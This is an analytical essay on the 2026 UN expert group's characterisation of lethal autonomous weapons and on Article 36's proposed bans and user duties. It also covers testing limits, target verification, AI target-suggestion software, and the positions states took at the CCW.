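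The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the new wording, which covers weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with deadly effect without a human operator intervening. The wording does not mention goals, reasoning or learning.

The UN transcript of the last day shows that, before the adoption, the chair put on record the group's understanding that this paragraph depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. An anti-missile gun therefore probably falls within the text, since its crew sets only a class of target and its shells can kill.

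The text draws the line in a different place. It excludes a system when the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets", such as, in the chair's example, a particular formation that they had identified. It covers a system that finds the targets itself when people have specified only a category. This is close to Article 36's distinction between weapons that strike a "what" and weapons for which a person has chosen the target. Ireland's delegate saw a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a specific target goes out of date as the weapon operates for longer and over a wider area. On 31 August the chair, with weapons that lie dormant for long periods in mind, proposed excluding a system only if people had also determined the moment of engagement.

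| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Can a weapon with fixed rules count? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 | It reasons about what to do without pre-defined goals | No |
| British doctrine, 2017 | It understands higher-level intent and chooses a course of action | No |
| China, 2018 | It has all five traits, including learning beyond human expectations | No |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | It selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | Yes, though the directive does not apply to mines |
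| ICRC, 2025 and 2026 | Sensor data and a generalized target profile trigger the strike | Yes, including mines |
| Expert group, September 2026 | It can identify, select and lethally engage a target without an operator's intervention | Yes, though the status of mines is arguable |

None of the three definitions in current use distinguishes automated from autonomous weapons. It is arguable whether the expert group's text covers mines, because it uses the verb "identify", and a pressure plate reacts to weight without identifying anything in the ordinary sense. A government that wanted to restore the distinction could try to read it into "identify". South Africa's proposal to write "positively identify" would have made this easier and would perversely have favoured weapons that are bad at telling targets apart, but the adopted wording omits "positively".

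Germany and France have abandoned the narrow scope. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of a morning meeting in August, records Germany's delegate saying that the characterisation should be "broader rather than too narrow". It also records France supporting a broad and technologically neutral characterisation because it does not prejudge which weapons states will prohibit or restrict. Minor gives essentially the same reply to the breadth objection. Britain had no working definition by the time of the House of Lords inquiry in 2023, when the defence ministry warned that an overly narrow one could soon be out of date. The British delegate's opening statement in August 2026 dealt with human accountability and did not address the definition. China did not block the September text, but this is weaker evidence of its position than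 an endorsement would be.

None of this shows that Article 36 persuaded anyone. In 2012, before Article 36 published its first paper on the subject, the Pentagon first defined autonomous weapons by what they do without an operator. Use of the phrase "target profile" is not proof either. Article 36 noted in 2019 that the defence sector already used it, and that Britain had spoken of "target sets or profiles" at the CCW that March.

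The wide scope also creates a problem that the old line would not have solved. Sari points out that the chair's earlier drafts required "functional integration", which tied each component to the working of the weapon. The later phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network where any of several sensors might find the target and any of several launchers might fire, people may not be able to say in advance which combination is the weapon. Equipment might then need a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I merely because it could contribute to an attack.

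The military powers have also not accepted the wide scope where it would constrain them. The September text is not binding, and Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the characterisation is only descriptive and does not prejudice future understandings. Italy wanted to leave any exclusion of particular weapons to later negotiations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the November Review Conference ended without a mandate for a treaty, so those negotiations have no date.

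## The rules Article 36 proposes, the objections and the response of states

A wide category does not settle which weapons states should ban or what they should ask of people who use the others. Moyes answered both questions in *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a three-page note that Article 36 published in November 2019. Article 36's 2020 leaflet, *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, applies the same rules to real weapons. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, hosts the leaflet online.

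The rules would cover every weapon that strikes whatever matches a target profile. States would ban those whose target profiles represent people and those too complex for their users to control. They would allow the rest but place duties on their users. According to the leaflet, the South Korean sentry gun Super aEgis II would be illegal in its automatic mode, because it fires on sensing a person. Brimstone would stay legal when searching a set area for tanks, and so would Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship.

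Users of a permitted weapon would have to know what could trigger it besides the intended targets, and what kind of force it applies. They would have to control the area and duration of its search, and make their legal judgement soon enough before the strike that it still fits the circumstances. They would also have to set the number of strikes in each attack. Only this last duty is easy to check, since a user either sets a number or does not. The duties on area and duration are close to circular, because users must limit both so that they "can fulfil their legal obligations", but those obligations apply to an attack, and the law does not define how large an attack can be. States would still have to add figures or worked examples for particular kinds of weapon.

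### The ban on targeting people

The ban would cover any target profile meant to represent people, whether or not the weapon kills. It would not cover a weapon that strikes a tank with its crew inside, or one that injures bystanders. *Target profiles* distinguishes Article 36's objection to identifying people by sensor from an objection to harming them at all.

Maya Brehm gave the fullest case for the ban in *Targeting people*, a second note that Article 36 published in November 2019. Brehm argues that killing a person for a reason requires somebody to consider that person. A commander who releases an anti-personnel weapon for six hours has considered only a type of person, and knows nothing about whoever walks past in the fifth hour. The law also lets attackers spare someone who fits the description of a lawful target, but nobody makes that choice if the weapon strikes every match. Moyes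 holds that this wrongs soldiers as well as civilians.

On this argument, it is hard to see why the ban should not also cover weapons that target crewed tanks. The crew die because their vehicle had a certain heat and shape, and nobody considered them individually either. In the podcast *Machines not targeting people* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Minor says that the other rules would deal with vehicles and buildings and that this one draws a moral line at reducing people themselves to objects, but that distinction makes little difference to the crew.

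The argument from surrender explains the boundary better. The law forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight because of wounds, unconsciousness, capture or surrender. A soldier can gain this protection in a second by dropping a rifle, but a heat sensor would register much the same body before and after. A tank usually remains a lawful target even after its crew abandon it. An attack by an anti-personnel weapon can therefore be unlawful even where there are no civilians, so the usual proposal to confine such weapons to areas without civilians would not solve the problem.

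Brehm's third argument is about mistakes. Detecting a gun, even in combination with clothing, gestures, height and location, does not establish that the person holding it is a lawful target. Legal categories such as "direct participation in hostilities" depend on what is happening at the time. Brehm points to American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked men whose behaviour fitted a pattern but whose identities they did not know. Article 36 also cites a 2012 *New York Times* report that the US government counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them. A presidential aide called this account a "wild oversimplification". Moyes sees little to stop someone from building age and sex into a target profile if officials could use them to classify the dead.

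Governments that oppose new rules answer that the law already forbids attacks on civilians and the wounded, whatever the weapon. Russia took this position at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons had big advantages under humanitarian law. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) likewise report in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that supporters of military AI expect more accurate operations and better compliance with the law. This argument has some merit, because a frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a doorway to stay alive, whereas an army could program a machine to wait for a clearer view and risk losing only the machine.

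Moyes conceded on the podcast that existing law does not straightforwardly require the ban, which he bases on morality and precaution. But he also asks governments that consider the law sufficient to say what it requires, and whether they would accept a weapon that selects people by biometrics or by perceived race, gender or age. If the law is clear, they should give the same answers. This is a fair challenge, but disagreement would show only that the law needs clarifying, which states could do without a ban.

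### Teaching a weapon what to spare

People who hope for better sensors often imagine a weapon that recognises what it must not hit. Brehm's main example is the "ethical governor" proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, software meant to block unlawful strikes. Brehm calls such ideas "imaginary techno-fixes" because they treat applying the law as a calculation. Moyes examines a simpler version, a weapon that holds fire when it detects, for example, the red cross on an ambulance.

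In cases of doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian. Moyes argues that a list of protected objects reverses this presumption, because civilians are safe only if the sensor detects something on the list. An ambulance with mud over its emblem would lose its protection. If fighters learn that a red cross stops the weapon, they have a reason to paint red crosses on their own trucks, which endangers real ambulances.

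The reversal is not inevitable. If an army adds a working filter to a weapon that it would have used anyway, in the same place and for the same time, the filter can only remove strikes. But commanders may rely on the filter and attack more often. If it halves civilian deaths per attack but the army attacks three times as often, total civilian deaths rise by half. Moyes suggests that commanders should estimate civilian harm as though the filter did not exist. That rule would keep most of the filter's benefit, and it makes a ban on such filters hard to justify. It would not make weapons that target people acceptable, because the commander would then have to assume that the weapon will fire on anyone who surrenders.

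Minor also sees an emerging norm against these weapons. The maker of Super aEgis II added a human approval step because its customers asked for one. But according to the podcast's host, the customers feared that the gun might make a mistake, and better sensors could ease that fear. Brehm's legal precedents are stronger evidence. States have banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers, and many have banned anti-personnel mines, because of what these weapons do to people. Moyes adds that a plain rule can pressure even governments that refuse to sign it, and that few armies had invested in weapons of this kind in 2021, an advantage that shrinks as armies buy them.

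### Can testing make a learning system understandable?

A ban on targeting people would still allow weapons that target vehicles, ships and buildings. Brehm therefore rejected the suggestion, in a German army paper of October 2019, that a ban on lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough. Article 36's second proposed ban, on complexity, covers weapons that change their own target profiles during use, and those whose profiles come from machine learning in such a way that commanders do not know what characteristics will trigger a strike.

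This differs somewhat from the standard in *Target profiles* three months earlier, which asked users to know only what would cause the weapon to fire. The difference matters for a neural network that engineers have tested at length but nobody can explain. If the tests show what the weapon will strike, its users meet the standard in *Target profiles*. The November note leaves some room for such a weapon, since its stated concern is that commanders cannot assess what will produce false positives. The leaflet is more direct and gives profiles built by machine learning as an example of a prohibited "black box".

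The August standard is better because protecting civilians depends on whether the user can predict how the weapon will behave in a particular place. Being able to explain how a weapon works is not enough, since anyone can explain a pressure mine and it still kills whoever steps on it.

Tests can support such a prediction only to a limited extent. Suppose engineers show a weapon 3,000 civilian vehicles and it ignores every one. A common statistical rule puts the highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of trials, or 0.1% here. If 10,000 civilian vehicles pass through the search area, that result is still compatible with about ten false matches. The calculation also assumes that the test vehicles are a random sample of those the weapon will meet. Snow, smoke, an unfamiliar make of lorry or an enemy trying to deceive the sensor can make that assumption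 false. Engineers cannot easily fill these gaps in testing, because it is hard to guess what else a learned profile will match.

A commander cannot learn from a weapon's average accuracy which objects it will misclassify, and Article 36 wants commanders to know this. In 2003, for example, Russia told the CCW that the fuzes of modern anti-vehicle mines could classify an object with a probability above 0.95, but that figure does not show what makes up the remaining 5%. Testing alone could probably meet the standard on a stretch of open sea with a few well-known types of ship, but probably not in a town.

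The law also limits what tests can do. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything "feasible" to verify that a target is a military objective. The legal scholar Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that this duty concerns the specific person or object, not its class. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and establishing which individual object is the target. When a commander sends a weapon to look for a class of object, nobody can do the last part before launch. The commander therefore cannot finish verifying the target when activating the weapon, although Sari reads the ICRC as requiring commanders to do so. The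 proportionality assessment is also incomplete, because it depends on verification.

Tests can give a commander grounds to believe that matches are usually correct, but they are not evidence of what is on a given road at a given time.

Sari's argument creates a problem for Article 36 as well as for armies. If verification continues after launch, either a person checks each target once the weapon has found it, or the machine's match counts as part of the verification. In the first case the weapon is no longer autonomous. Article 36 resists the second, since *Target profiles* warns that relying on a machine to distinguish combatants from civilians later erodes human responsibility. Yet Brimstone and Phalanx, which Article 36 would allow, depend on machine matching. Tight limits on area and time improve the commander's prediction, but they do not make it a check on an individual object. The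 best defence of these weapons is probably that the duty to verify covers only what is "feasible", and a crew with seconds to stop a missile can do little more.

### Software that proposes targets

Super aEgis II falls outside Article 36's core category when an operator clicks to confirm an attack, although its camera and target profile do not change. In 2021 Minor called target-suggestion software "hugely problematic" but said the proposed treaty did not cover it.

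Article 36's *Sensor-based targeting systems* summarises a paper in which Anna Turek suggested a way to close this gap. Turek treats the part that finds targets as a system in its own right, and an autonomous weapon as one that applies force automatically on the basis of such a system. Rules could then also cover targeting systems that only make suggestions to an operator, so an army could not escape regulation just by having the operator click to approve them. The rules could require enough independent human engagement to make the operator's decision meaningful.

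Turek's approach would need separate rules for separate uses. If states simply extended the ban on profiles of people to the targeting component, they would outlaw a camera that highlights a figure for a soldier to examine. Such a camera might help the soldier see that the figure is a child. The word "sensor" also limits the proposal, because software that compiles target lists from phone records and intelligence databases may have little connection to any sensor on a weapon.

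Article 36 addressed that wider group of systems in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Moyes with Albane Guyot, on 27 March 2026. The paper called on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. It proposed that the rules should prevent these systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, let people refuse to have their personal data fed into these systems, and require states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results.

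The statement says that these systems have so far led to more attacks with little human evaluation, but gives no figures or cases. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) describes how this could happen: shorter decision cycles leave less time to deliberate, long target lists make careful review difficult, and output that looks authoritative encourages people to defer to it. An operator in that position resembles someone who presses a button when a computer prompts them, which Article 36 refused to count as control in 2016.

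Even so, a halt would be hard to define and harder to enforce. Sari distinguishes decision-support software from autonomous weapons because the software does not itself apply force, so the rules on weapons do not apply to it in the same way. The people using it must still verify targets. "Primary basis" also has no obvious test. If an analyst adds one intercepted call to a machine's recommendation, it is unclear which of the two is primary. Article 36 argues that imagined benefits to civilians should not outweigh harm seen in real wars. This principle is reasonable, but applying it would require comparing attacks planned with and without the software, and the armies that hold those records have little reason to publish them. The demand for disclosure may therefore be the most useful part of the statement.

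### What states and others have taken up

Stop Killer Robots has adopted Article 36's structure of two bans and a set of duties. This is only weak evidence that the proposal has persuaded independent groups, because Moyes coordinated the campaign until 2024. The ICRC's agreement is stronger evidence. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or are designed or used to apply force against people, and limiting the targets, duration, area and scale of use of all others. The ICRC restated its recommendation of new binding rules in its October 2025 position paper.

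Governments have gone less far. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding instrument at the midpoint of the November 2026 Review Conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A government can support a treaty without supporting a ban on targeting people, so the count does not measure support for Article 36's rules.

The expert group's report of 4 September 2026 adopts parts of Article 36's proposed structure. The group's chair told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the report affirms existing humanitarian law and related prohibitions, and requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance. It also sets out measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the basis that people must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is close to Article 36's duty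 of understanding. The chair did not list a ban on targeting people among the agreed measures, or mention a separate ban on unpredictable weapons, which one delegation had requested in January, according to Reaching Critical Will.

Several governments read even the agreed wording narrowly. According to the UN transcript of the closing session, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia said that states should choose their own forms of control. Austria, which wanted a treaty, complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

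The report then went to the Review Conference. On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed that states negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A CCW protocol binds the states that join it. Six days after Schialer's proposal, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold sees as a sign of broad support for international controls.

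The CCW needs consensus, however, and the conference settled for less. States agreed to talks that aim to regulate the weapons by 2028, but opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel left open whether the result will be legally binding, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The expert group's 2023 mandate, which a United Nations (2025) document reproduces, had also left this open by asking for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". After three more years of talks, states have a text but have not settled the question.
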